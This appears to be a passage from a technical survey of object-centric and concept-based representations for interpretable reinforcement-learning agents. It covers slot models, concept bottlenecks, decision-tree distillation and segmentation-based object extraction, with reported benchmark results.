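$$\hat{x}(p) = \sum_i m_i(p)\, c_i(p).$$

The training loss is the squared difference between the reconstructed image and the original, so it has no term for objects. The bottleneck pushes the model to separate them. A ball appears in many images, each time next to different objects. A slot that holds only the ball can encode it the same way every time, whereas a slot that holds the ball and half a block must encode every combination of the two.

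Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two groupings of pixels agree. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They left out background pixels, as earlier work had done. CLEVR6 scenes contain up to six simple rendered solids, Multi-dSprites scenes contain up to five flat shapes, and Tetrominoes scenes contain three block-shaped pieces.

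| Model | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | not reported |
| Ordinary network with ordered slots | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

In the last row, a plain network that outputs the slots in a fixed order replaces Slot Attention. It does much worse, so having several vectors is not enough. On eight GPUs, Slot Attention trained in about 24 hours, while IODINE took seven days. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of at most six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when given eleven slots.

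The score for Tetrominoes leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model cut the image into stripes. Locatello and colleagues note that such a run can be recognised by its high reconstruction error. They also tested how much the model depends on colour. It scored 98.5 on a grey version of CLEVR6, but only 69.4 on white shapes against black. All of these scenes are synthetic and have simple backgrounds, and Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures.

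### Reconstructing features in place of pixels

*Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) tested an enlarged Slot Attention on synthetic scenes with about 1,000 scanned objects and detailed backgrounds. The model did only about as well as cutting each image into regular blocks. So did SLATE, a slot model that uses a more powerful decoder to reconstruct compressed image codes.

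The paper attributes poor object separation in photographs to the training signal, pixel error, which a model can reduce quickly by getting the colours roughly right. This helps in CLEVR because each object tends to have one colour. In a photograph, a striped shirt contains several colours, and one of them may match the wall behind it. A slot that groups pixels by colour then splits the shirt and merges part of it with the wall.

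The paper's own model, DINOSAUR, keeps Slot Attention and changes what the decoder reconstructs. It starts from a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and repeatedly updates each patch's vector with a weighted average over the others. A method called DINO has already trained this network on a large collection of photographs without labels. DINOSAUR freezes it, groups its patch vectors $h$ into slots, and trains the decoder to reproduce those vectors:

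$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{Decoder}(\text{slots}) - h \rVert^2.$$

DINO's vectors vary little within an object, even where the colours vary a lot, so a slot can describe a whole shirt compactly. DINOSAUR clearly beat the earlier models on the synthetic scenes and was the first unsupervised slot model to work on COCO and Pascal VOC, two standard collections of everyday photographs. Features from three other self-supervised methods also worked reasonably well.

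The resulting objects depend on the pretrained network. When the researchers trained the encoder further along with the slots, the slots stopped focusing on objects. The objects also depend on which layer of the network is used. *MUFASA* (Bock, Schüßler and colleagues, 2026) applies Slot Attention to several layers of a DINO network. In one photograph, using layer 10 put a dog and a person into the same slot, while using later layers separated them but added noise from the background. Combining the slots from several layers gave better masks than using any one layer. The choice of network and layers therefore influences what an agent given these slots can treat as one thing, even if no one labels any objects.

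### Where the grouping comes from

Slot Attention has many learned parts, and it isn't obvious which of them find the objects. Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, removed them all from the grouping step. They treat slots as particles that move among fixed patch vectors $x_j$ according to

$$s_i \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_j a_{ij}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, s_i \cdot x_j}}{\sum_l e^{\beta\, s_l \cdot x_j}},$$

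where $\beta$ sets how sharply the shares favour the best match. The learned maps, the recurrent unit and the refining network are gone. What remains is close to soft k-means, a standard clustering method in which each point divides its membership among several centres and each centre moves to the weighted mean of its points. The main difference is that k-means compares distances and this rule compares dot products.

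In the ball-and-block example, slot A was at (0.87, 0.13) and slot B at (0.25, 0.75) after one round. With $\beta = 5$, A's share is now 0.96 for each ball patch and 0.04 for the block patch, so the slots move to (0.98, 0.02) and (0.08, 0.92). A small difference between the slots has become a nearly clean division without any learning in the loop. With $\beta = 1$, A's shares would be only 0.65 and 0.35, and the two slots would converge.

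Joy and colleagues compared Slot Attention with a version without learned parts on Pascal VOC, using six slots and the patch vectors of a frozen DINO network. They measured mean best overlap, which is the average overlap between each labelled object and its best-fitting predicted mask, on a scale from 0 to 100. With the shares as masks, Slot Attention scored 38.3 and the version without learned parts 37.4, while k-means scored 30.5. With masks from a trained decoder, the gap between Slot Attention and the version without learned parts was wider, at 35.3 against 32.2. Slot Attention also reconstructed the features slightly better.

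Since the encoder was frozen and the grouping rule had no learned parts, most of the grouping must come from similarities already in DINO's features, which the competition between slots turns into clusters. The learned parts seem to affect what a slot contains more than which patches it covers. When a slot merges two objects, the pretrained features are therefore the first place to look for the cause. The result does not carry over directly to the original Slot Attention, which has to learn suitable features from pixels. Joy and colleagues also tested only one dataset and one encoder, with three training runs per method.

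Experiments with a plain weighted sum show why Slot Attention also takes a mean. With the sum, slots that receive small shares of the attention shrink, their shares fall further, and eventually only a few slots remain active. This collapsed version still got the highest adjusted Rand index (ARI) in the comparison, 0.50 against 0.19 for Slot Attention, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score ignores the background, so it doesn't penalize merging an object with everything around it. High foreground scores on photographs are somewhat suspect for this reason.

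### Keeping a slot on the same object

An agent also needs each slot to follow the same object from frame to frame. If a model draws new random slots for every frame, the ball in Pong may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next, so the change in slot 2 does not give the ball's velocity.

Video models use the slots from one frame as the starting point for the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes SAVi as adding a training target, optical flow, which records how each point of the image moves. The parts of a rigid object tend to move together, so flow helps to group them. SAVi's successor, SAVi++, predicts depth. Both models need measurements that ordinary video doesn't include.

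SlotContrast, the method in *Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (2024), needs only the video. Its loss is small when a slot resembles itself in the next frame more than it resembles any other slot there. For slot $i$ at time $t$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\left(\cos(s_t^i, s_{t+1}^i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_k \exp\left(\cos(s_t^i, s_{t+1}^k)/\tau\right)},$$

where the cosine measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. Take $\tau = 0.1$ and a slot with a similarity of 0.9 to its successor. If the only other slot has a similarity of 0.2, the loss is about 0.001. If the other slot has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.31, so training pushes the two apart. For two identical balls, the difference has to come from something other than looks, such as position.

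Slots still swap objects, particularly when the objects move fast or pass behind one another. One reason, according to *Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), is that each slot uses a single vector for two conflicting purposes. The vector must change whenever its object turns or the light changes in order to reconstruct the frame, but it should stay the same to keep its identity.

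The other reason is the weighted mean, the same step that keeps slots from going unused in still images. Suppose a slot's object disappears behind a tree, and the slot gets a share of only 0.05 in each of three patches showing another object. Dividing each share by the slot's total gives weights of one third. A slot with shares of 0.95 in those patches gets the same weights, so the slot whose object is hidden takes in the other object's patches just as fully.

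Tran and colleagues give each slot one vector for current appearance and another for identity, and apply the contrastive loss only to the identity vector. They also multiply each weight by the square root of the raw share. In the example, this shrinks the idle slot's update to 22% of its former size and the dominant slot's to 97%.

On YouTube-VIS, a collection of real videos, Tran and colleagues report an ARI of 55.0, compared with 46.0 for the best earlier method. They compute the score over whole videos, so it falls when slots swap objects. In one clip, a bear disappears behind a waterfall and keeps its slot when it comes out, whereas SlotContrast loses track of it. But 55 out of 100 is far from reliable tracking, and they list long occlusions as unsolved. A policy that computes velocities from slots will therefore sometimes subtract the position of one object from that of another.

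### Properties inside a slot

A slot that holds only one ball is still a list of perhaps 64 or 192 numbers, and no single number has to represent the ball's colour. Slot Attention separates objects from one another but has no mechanism for separating an object's properties, so every slot can still mix properties together in the way that made a plain autoencoder unreadable.

Block-slot attention addresses this by dividing each slot into blocks, each meant to hold one attribute, such as colour or shape. SysBinder, one such model, also builds each block from a small set of learned prototype vectors, which encourages a block to hold recurring values like "red". Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) object in *LINSLOT* that the method assumes every slot splits evenly into attributes, and that it needs a specialised decoder and a lot of tuning.

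They first checked whether ordinary slots already have a usable structure. Their hypothesis is that a slot is approximately a sum of contributions from its attributes,

$$s \approx f_{\text{colour}}(c_1) + f_{\text{shape}}(c_2) + f_{\text{position}}(c_3) + b.$$

If a slot is the sum of vectors for an object's attributes, subtracting the slot of a red ball from that of a blue ball in the same place leaves only the difference between red and blue. Adding this difference to the slot of a red cube should produce the slot of a blue cube. Gandhi and colleagues tried this with several slot models. When they decoded the altered slots, the intended attribute changed in the images.

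To measure how closely slots follow the rule, Gandhi and colleagues made pairs of images in which one attribute of one object changes. They then compared the direction of the change in the slot with the direction for the same change in a different object. If slots were exact sums of attribute vectors, the two directions would be identical and their cosine similarity would be 1. For Slot Attention on CLEVR-Easy, which has two or three plain objects per scene, the similarity averaged 0.66, compared with 0.22 for directions that belong to different attributes. For another slot model on the more realistic MOVi-C scenes, the figures were 0.22 and 0.10, so the evidence for a sum is much weaker there. They attribute the weaker result to errors in finding the objects.

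An attribute also takes up more than one direction in a slot. On CLEVR-Easy, changes in colour take up about five effective dimensions of the 64-dimensional slot, and changes in position take up between five and six. A person can look for the small set of directions along which colour varies, but cannot read it off one latent.

LinSlot uses this structure to extract attributes. It first trains Slot Attention as usual, then projects each slot onto 192 learned directions. A set of blocks competes for the resulting pieces, as slots compete for patches. Each block becomes a mixture of 64 stored vectors, and training requires the sum of the transformed blocks to stay close to the original slot.

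With its standard settings, LinSlot scored 0.969 for disentanglement, 0.732 for completeness and 0.962 for informativeness on Eastwood and Williams's scale. Its foreground ARI was 0.912. Each block therefore represents almost exclusively one attribute, but some attributes are spread over several blocks. Training both stages at once lowered disentanglement to 0.847 and completeness to 0.599. Removing the recurrent unit and the refining network from the block stage slightly raised all four scores, much as Joy and colleagues found for the grouping of patches.

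LinSlot had higher disentanglement and completeness than SysBinder on CLEVR-Easy and on CLEVR-Hard, which adds material, size and many more colours. On CLEVR-Tex, where objects and background have realistic textures, it did about as well as the best method. When the researchers swapped blocks between two objects, even the best SysBinder run had difficulty with size on CLEVR-Hard. All three datasets show two or three objects per picture, and the model does not explicitly represent the background or the lighting. Gandhi and colleagues prove that the blocks are recoverable if the slots are already correct and certain other assumptions hold. The blocks are not named, so a person still has to find out what each one holds, for example by swapping it between two objects and looking at the decoded picture.

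### What a policy receives

A policy built on slots receives $K$ vectors in no particular order. If the random starting slots are reordered, Slot Attention outputs the same vectors in the new order. This lets any slot hold any object, but an ordinary policy network concatenates its inputs and has separate weights for each position, so with six slots it would have to learn to act the same way for all 720 possible orders.

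A transformer without position codes produces the same output regardless of the order of the slots. It updates each slot with a weighted average over the others, using the same learned parameters for every slot, and then combines the results into one vector for the policy. Because it compares slots in pairs, it also suits tasks that depend on relations between objects.

In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained agents on slots from SLATE in four simple games with coloured shapes. They compared the success rates of agents that combined the slots with a transformer and agents that combined them with an ordinary network.

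| Task | Transformer | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a fixed target and avoid other objects | 98.5% | 90% |
| Push the target to a given place | 78.7% | 3% |
| Find the object that has no duplicate | 97.9% | 23.8% |
| Find the object with a unique colour or shape | 98% | 22.9% |

The ordinary network does well only in the first game, where the target always looks the same and relations between objects matter little. It fails at the comparisons, even though it receives the same slots. Yoon and colleagues note that the slots may not have separated colour from shape, and suggest that the transformer extracted these properties itself.

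The slots divide the scene into objects, but the transformer then merges them into one unlabeled vector, which the policy acts on. This loses some of the interpretability that the slots provide.

A readable rule would have to work on the slots directly and identify them by their contents, because slot 3 may hold the ball in one game and a paddle in the next. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classification by training small networks to predict each slot's shape, colour, size and material from labelled examples. Because the slots have no fixed order, an algorithm first has to match slots to labelled objects. Symbolic rules can then refer to a small metal cube, using words that came from the people who labelled the data.

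## The case for states made of named objects and relations

Even if a network separates a scene into clean factors or slots, a person still has to work out what each one represents. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Quentin Delfosse, Wolfgang Stammer, Kristian Kersting and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt argue that people can inspect a policy only if each of its steps, starting with its inputs, uses concepts they already understand. They write that unsupervised methods offer "no guarantee" of learning such concepts. The group therefore fixes the meanings in advance, and its agents act on a list of named objects and relations between them, such as the distance from a paddle to the ball.

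### Concept bottleneck models

The idea comes from image classification. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies classifiers of the form $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts a set of human-named concepts from the image $x$ and $f$ predicts the answer from those concepts alone. For knee x-rays, $g$ predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and $f$ grades the arthritis from these ten values. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, she can overwrite its value, and $f$ recomputes the grade. This works only because $f$ does not also receive the image, from which it could still pick up the false bone spur.

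Training requires images labelled with both the concepts and the answer. One can train $f$ on the true concepts, train it on $g$'s predictions once $g$ is finished, or train both together on the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}}.$$

Training both together lets the task influence what the concept values encode, so $f$ may depend on information that isn't part of a concept's named meaning. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists separate training among the proposed remedies for this leakage.

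The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the jointly trained model did slightly better than an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, it was wrong 19.9% of the time, against 17.5% for the ordinary network and 24% for a model whose two parts learned independently. When Koh and colleagues used linear probes to read the bird concepts out of the ordinary network, the probes were wrong on 9.3% of the concepts, while the bottleneck models were wrong on about 3%. So a network trained only on the task doesn't necessarily make people's concepts easy to read. The comparison did not include networks trained to disentangle factors.

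### From frame to action in a SCoBot

In a policy, $g$ turns the image into concepts and $f$ turns the concepts into an action. The Darmstadt group added a second bottleneck because most games depend on how objects relate to one another. They call the result a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t.$$

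The object extractor $\omega$ turns the latest frames $s_t$ into a list of objects $\Omega_t$. Each entry gives the object's class, current and previous positions, size, colour and, in some games, orientation.

The relation extractor $\mu$ has nothing to learn. It applies a fixed set of functions to the objects and produces a list of relations $\Gamma_t$. The set includes distances along each axis, straight-line distance, speed, velocity, the centre point between two objects and the name of a colour. For the Pong frame described earlier, with the agent's paddle at a height of 60 and the ball at x = 80, y = 42, some of the values are:

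| Relation | Value |
|---|---|
| Vertical distance from own paddle to ball | −18 |
| Horizontal distance from own paddle to ball | −60 |
| Vertical distance from own paddle to opponent's | −10 |
| Velocity of ball | (2, 1) |
| Speed of ball | 2.2 |

A person can add functions to the set, such as the height at which the ball will reach the paddle, which the corrected Pong rule requires.

The policy needs its inputs in a fixed order, even though objects appear and disappear. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* describes a version in which each class has a set number of places. The program fills them in order of distance from a key object such as the player, drops surplus objects and enters zeros for missing ones. Class names therefore provide the order that slots lack, though "the second-nearest car" may be a different car a moment later.

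The action selector $\rho$ starts as a small neural network trained with standard reinforcement learning. The researchers then replace this network with a decision tree that imitates it.

### Distilling a network into a tree

As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes them, decision-tree policies compare one input with a cutoff at each internal node and name an action at each leaf. A person can find the agent's action by starting at the top and following the answers down. But trees are hard to train directly on reward. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, instead fit a tree to the behaviour of a trained network. Their algorithm, VIPER, has four steps:

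1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state together with the network's action.
2. A standard tree-fitting method learns to predict the action from the state.
3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead to states that the network's own games never reached, and VIPER labels each of them with the action the network would have taken.
4. VIPER adds these states to its collection, fits a new tree to a weighted sample of the collection and returns to step 3. After a set number of rounds it keeps the tree that plays best.

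Without the weights, this is an older algorithm called DAGGER. VIPER's weights make the tree most accurate where a mistake would be expensive. The weight of a state is the gap between the best and the worst action-value there:

$$w(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a) - \min_a Q^*(s,a).$$

When the ball has just left the agent's paddle, the three movements may have action-values of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60. The weight is then only 0.02, because almost any move will do. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values may be 0.60, −0.80 and −0.90, which gives a weight of 1.5, so VIPER draws this state 75 times as often as the first. Some networks, including the ones in SCoBots, output action probabilities rather than action-values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability instead.

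In Pong with symbolic inputs, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a tree with a perfect score, while DAGGER needed 7,967. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that Pong trees of equal size from the two methods scored about the same on average. They suggest that VIPER's size advantage may disappear when a tree can compare two inputs with each other, as theirs could. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees are not the best possible compromise between size and performance.

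A program can check a tree of 769 nodes, which is too large for a person to follow by hand. Bastani and colleagues demonstrated such a check on a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a tree of 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests. They then used a constraint solver, a program that searches for values meeting a list of conditions, to look for a starting position from which the tree would lose. The solver found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle oscillated and could miss the ball. They added a node at the top of the tree for such cases, and the solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds, but it required exact equations for the ball's motion, which they had for the toy game and not for Atari Pong.

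### Why a tree needs explicit relations

The simplest Pong rule depends on whether the ball is above the paddle. A decision tree that receives only the two heights can't test this directly, because each node compares one height with a fixed number. It has to approximate the comparison through a series of tests, such as whether the ball is above 40 and then whether the paddle is above 50. If each height can take 100 values, an exact tree needs at least 199 leaves. If the vertical distance is also an input, two leaves are enough. A neural network doesn't need this input because a single unit with weights of 1 and −1 on the two heights can compute the distance.

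The Darmstadt researchers tested this by removing the relation functions. The neural version of their agents did noticeably worse in one of nine games, and the tree version in six.

Kohler and colleagues used a more automatic approach, giving the tree the difference between every pair of inputs. On Atari games, no tree without these differences came close to the network it imitated, however many nodes it had. With them, trees of 64 nodes matched or beat the network in six of eight games. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Seaquest's 172 inputs make 14,706 pairs, and the method ran out of memory until the researchers dropped inputs that never change, leaving 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs. Many of the differences, such as one object's horizontal position minus another's vertical position, mean nothing to a reader, which is one reason to choose the relations by hand.

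### One decision in Skiing

In Skiing, the player steers downhill through gates, each marked by two flags. Suppose the object extractor detects the skier at x = 60 and the next two flags at x = 80 and x = 112. The relation extractor computes the signed horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag, 80 − 60 = 20. One path through the SCoBot's tree leads to the action "right" if this distance exceeds 15, so the agent turns right.

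A reader can check this reasoning. The skier is to the left of the gate and would pass outside it, so turning right makes sense. Because the rule uses a distance, it applies wherever the gate stands. The reader can also see that the test fails at x = 65, when the skier is still 15 pixels short of the gate, so other branches must decide what happens next.

### Removing concepts and adding rewards

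An expert can change what the agent learns by removing some of the named concepts and training the agent on the rest. The expert can delete an object, a property, a relation function or an action, or stop a function from applying to a particular pair of objects. In Pong, the expert can remove the scores, the colours and the distance between the two paddles. If the expert deletes the opponent's paddle, no test in the decision tree can refer to it. The Darmstadt group did this to correct agents that had learned to follow the opponent instead of the ball.

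Removing concepts also saves computation. Over nine games, training took an average of 7 hours 35 minutes with the expert's selection and 12 hours 27 minutes without it. But the selection requires knowledge of each game. For example, colour is irrelevant in Pong but distinguishes vulnerable ghosts from dangerous ones in Ms. Pac-Man.

The expert can also add a reward that is a weighted sum of concepts,

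$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_{g \in \Gamma_t} \alpha_g\, g,$$

with a positive weight $\alpha_g$ for whatever the agent should increase and a negative one for whatever it should reduce. With a weight of −0.01 on the size of the vertical gap between paddle and ball, the Pong frame above gives a reward of −0.18. An untrained agent in Pong waits about 2,230 steps for its first reward, because it rarely hits a winning shot by accident. When the researchers rewarded it for staying level with the ball, a winning shot came about every 820 steps.

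A reward made of readable terms can still be wrong. In Skiing, the researchers first based the reward on the horizontal distances to the two flags, hoping that the agent would ski between them. It learned to stop between them instead, so they added a term for the skier's speed. The repair was simple because the terms had names, but the researchers had to watch the agent to notice the fault.

### Where the objects come from

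All of this requires a reliable list of objects. The SCoBot experiments got this list from OCAtari, which can read the objects from the 128 bytes of memory where an Atari game stores its state. To find out what the bytes mean, Delfosse and colleagues had people and programs play the games while a colour-based search tracked the objects on the screen. They looked for bytes that correlated with the objects' properties, and changed individual bytes to see how the picture changed. Reading memory is about 50 times faster than searching by colour, and it keeps track of objects that blink or overlap.

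Over seven games, detecting objects by reading memory averaged an F1 score of 93.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. Of two systems that discover objects without labels, SPACE averaged 31.5 and the later SPOC averaged 77.3.

Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) automate part of the decoding in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*. Their program searches for formulas such as "ball height = byte value − 14", and a language model then names the variables. In Pong, the program also took the byte for the ball's vertical speed to be the opponent's speed, because the opponent follows the ball and the two speeds nearly always match. They also point out that listing objects doesn't by itself remove such correlations, so an agent with a perfect object list can still rely on the wrong object.

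A robot can't read objects from game memory, so it must rely on a detector that makes mistakes. To imitate one, the Darmstadt group hid 5% of the objects and randomly shifted positions by a few pixels. The neural version of their agents still learned comparable policies in every game but Kangaroo. Real detectors make errors that are harder to handle than this simulated noise. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* used SPACE as its detector, with additional training on motion. In Pong, the best rule-based agent scored 14.4 with the detected objects and 15.0 with the true ones, but in Boxing the scores were 51.8 and 91.2. In Skiing, the system classified many trees as the player.

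Supervised detectors avoid some of these errors but need labelled examples. Newer segmentation models let a person describe the objects in words. The first two versions of the Segment Anything Model, or SAM, needed a click or a box for each object (*SAM3-I*, 2025). *SAM 3* (2025) introduces a version that takes a short noun phrase, such as "soccer player", then outlines every matching object in an image and tracks each one through a video. It doubled the performance of earlier systems on its own benchmark, but it has trouble with terms outside its training domain.

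SAM 3 finds named things but not relations between them. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) tested a robot system that combined SAM 3 with other vision models and had to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge. In the last twenty rounds, three of four runs failed every time to locate the regions they needed, typically returning the shelf below the top one. None of the vision models represented "top", so the program connecting them had to work out which shelf that was. A SCoBot divides the work this way by design, using a detector to find the shelves and an explicit function to pick the highest.

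### Getting by with fewer labels

A network can also learn the concepts from labels while the agent trains, but labelling every state the agent passes through would take millions of labels. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduces the labelling in three ways. It alternates between learning concepts and learning to act, because the agent reaches new situations as it improves. It keeps only a random share of the frames, since consecutive frames are nearly identical. It also trains several concept predictors and requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most. With 5,000 labels in Pong and 300 in DoorKey, a grid world with a locked door, the agents came close to the best possible reward. An earlier method used 10 million labels in Pong and 4 million in DoorKey.

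They also tried replacing the human labeller with GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024. The agents reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two grid worlds, but stayed below 25% in Pong, Boxing and a pole-balancing task. GPT-4o got 87% of the Pong labels wrong, in a task that required exact values out of hundreds of possibilities. Newer models may read positions better, but any model needs several frames to judge a velocity.

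More recent work gives the labelling model easier questions. In *ConceptTree* (2026), a language model proposes yes-or-no concepts for a robot task, GPT-5.1 marks which of them hold in each image, and these marks become the training labels. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two alternatives, measuring how well an image matches a phrase and running a detector for named objects. None of these methods requires a person to label the images, but someone should still check the labels, because a readable rule is misleading if its concepts are mislabelled.

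*CDE* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to reconstruct the labelled objects as a side task, rather than giving such noisy labels to the policy directly. This task directs the agent's exploration towards those objects. The agent succeeded in 80% of attempts at a manipulation task with a real robot arm. But its policy can also use information outside the named concepts, so a person can't read its decisions from those concepts.

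### What the approach costs

Someone has to choose the concepts in advance, and their meanings vary from game to game. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with "left of". In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder matters only if the player is on the same platform. In Seaquest, a submarine can be left of a diver at any depth. In Skiing, the useful comparison is with the midpoint between two flags. Earlier agents of this kind needed a separate handwritten function for each game.

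Shindo and colleagues start with a general definition of "left" from a language model and let the agent adjust it as it learns from reward. The agent gets less reward if training keeps it too close to the original definition, but with too much freedom, the function called "left" may stop meaning left. Learned relations therefore bring back some of the uncertainty about meaning that named concepts were supposed to remove.

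Some parts of a scene don't fit into a list of objects. The Darmstadt group names mazes and platforms as open problems, and suggests that a path-finding program could supply the missing information for Ms. Pac-Man. To reward the player in Kangaroo for climbing towards the top floor, they had to calculate the current platform from the player's height, using a formula that fits only that game.

The policies can also grow too large to read. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on OCAtari, write in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that symbolic rules for individual joystick movements become too complex. They use rules only to choose among skills, such as surfacing when the submarine in Seaquest runs low on oxygen, and train a neural network to carry out each skill. A person can then read what the agent is trying to do, but not why it makes a particular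 movement. The experiments still take the list of objects directly from the game.

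## The case for reading objects out of general-purpose visual features

An agent that acts on named objects needs a detector to find them, and a slot model has to learn its slots before an agent can use them. Some researchers think that large vision networks, already trained on millions of ordinary images, have made much of this work unnecessary. One group would use a segmentation model to cut each object out of the image and then encode the pieces separately. Another group points out that ordinary pretrained networks already group patches into objects without being trained to. This group would keep the dense features, the grid of patch vectors that such a network produces, because it expects slots to lose information.

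### Cutting objects out of the image

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that segmentation models already separate objects well enough in the image itself. Its method, OCCAM, needs no training of its own. A segmentation model produces one mask per object. For each mask, OCCAM paints everything outside it grey, crops the image to the object, enlarges the crop to full size and passes it to an ordinary image encoder. This gives one vector per object, as slots do, but the number of vectors can vary with the scene.

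They compared masks on two sets of synthetic scenes with scanned everyday objects: MOVi-C, with 3 to 10 objects per scene, and MOVi-E, with 11 to 23. The first three rows of the table are slot models, and FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR that also fine-tunes its encoder. HQES and SAM are segmentation models. "Overlap" is the mean best overlap between objects and masks.

| Model | MOVi-C, foreground ARI | MOVi-C, overlap | MOVi-E, foreground ARI | MOVi-E, overlap |
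|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Unlike the slot models, HQES and SAM were trained on labelled masks, so the table doesn't show that slots are a poor way to learn without labels. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that researchers no longer have a good reason to avoid labels, now that pretrained segmentation models work on new kinds of images.

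Cutting objects out helps with interpreting a policy because pixels outside an object's mask can't affect its vector. If the mask is right, the vector for Pong's ball carries no information about the opponent's paddle. A slot doesn't guarantee this, because its encoder mixes information from across the image before the grouping starts. But cropping also removes the ball's position and size, which the policy would have to get from the mask.

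Rubinstein and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers that rely too much on backgrounds. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows birds against land or water, and classifiers often misclassify water birds shown over land. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, was 83.6% accurate on its worst combination of bird and background. Isolating the bird raised this to 92.1% with FT-DINOSAUR's masks and 96.0% with HQES's.

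These gains depend on knowing the correct class. OCCAM has to choose which cut-out to classify, and in this test it chose the one for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability. With a rule that needs no label and instead uses the average uncertainty of five classifiers, HQES's masks reached only 86.8% on Waterbirds and lowered accuracy on the ImageNet-9 dataset from 91.9% to 88.6%. An agent could avoid choosing a cut-out by passing every object to the policy, but the policy would then have to learn from reward which objects matter.

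*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies pretrained segmentation to Atari games. A person draws six masks per game, and the video segmentation model Cutie uses them to find the same objects in other frames. The researchers doubled the height and width of the frames to help Cutie find small objects, such as the ball in Pong. They defend the hand-drawn masks by comparing them to telling a new player the rules. Drawing six masks is little work, but someone still has to decide which objects are important.

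### Grouping inside a pretrained network

DINOSAUR depends on the fact that patches of one object have similar vectors in a DINO network. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, measured this grouping directly. They trained a probe that takes the vectors $x$ and $y$ of two patches and estimates the probability that both patches belong to the same object:

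$$p = \sigma\left(x^\top W y + b\right).$$

Training sets the matrix $W$ and the number $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Li and colleagues call the predicted property IsSameObject.

The probe multiplies the two vectors because adding them would not work. Suppose one latent is +1 on every patch of a ball and −1 on every patch of a block. The product is 1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for patches of different objects. The sum is 2 for two ball patches, 0 for a mixed pair and −2 for two block patches, so no single cutoff on the sum separates same-object pairs from mixed pairs.

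Li and colleagues trained the probe on ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. On DINOv2-Large, a successor to DINO, the probe was right for 90.2%, with nearly two thirds fewer errors than that baseline. It reached 84.2% on a network trained to classify images and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images. The grouping therefore depends on how the network is trained, not on the architecture alone.

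A network could pass much of this test by recognising classes, since a patch showing a dog and a patch showing a chair must belong to different objects. A probe limited to class labels did worse than the full probe, so the vectors also hold information about individual objects. How well they separate objects of the same class depends on the layer. In a test picture with several red cars and a red boat, the middle layers of DINOv2 separated the cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them.

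To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues took the part of each patch vector that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. Overlap scores for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1 to 28.2, and DINO's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. This suggests that grouping patches helps the network with the task it was trained for. Li and colleagues caution that the probe may not cleanly separate grouping information from other features.

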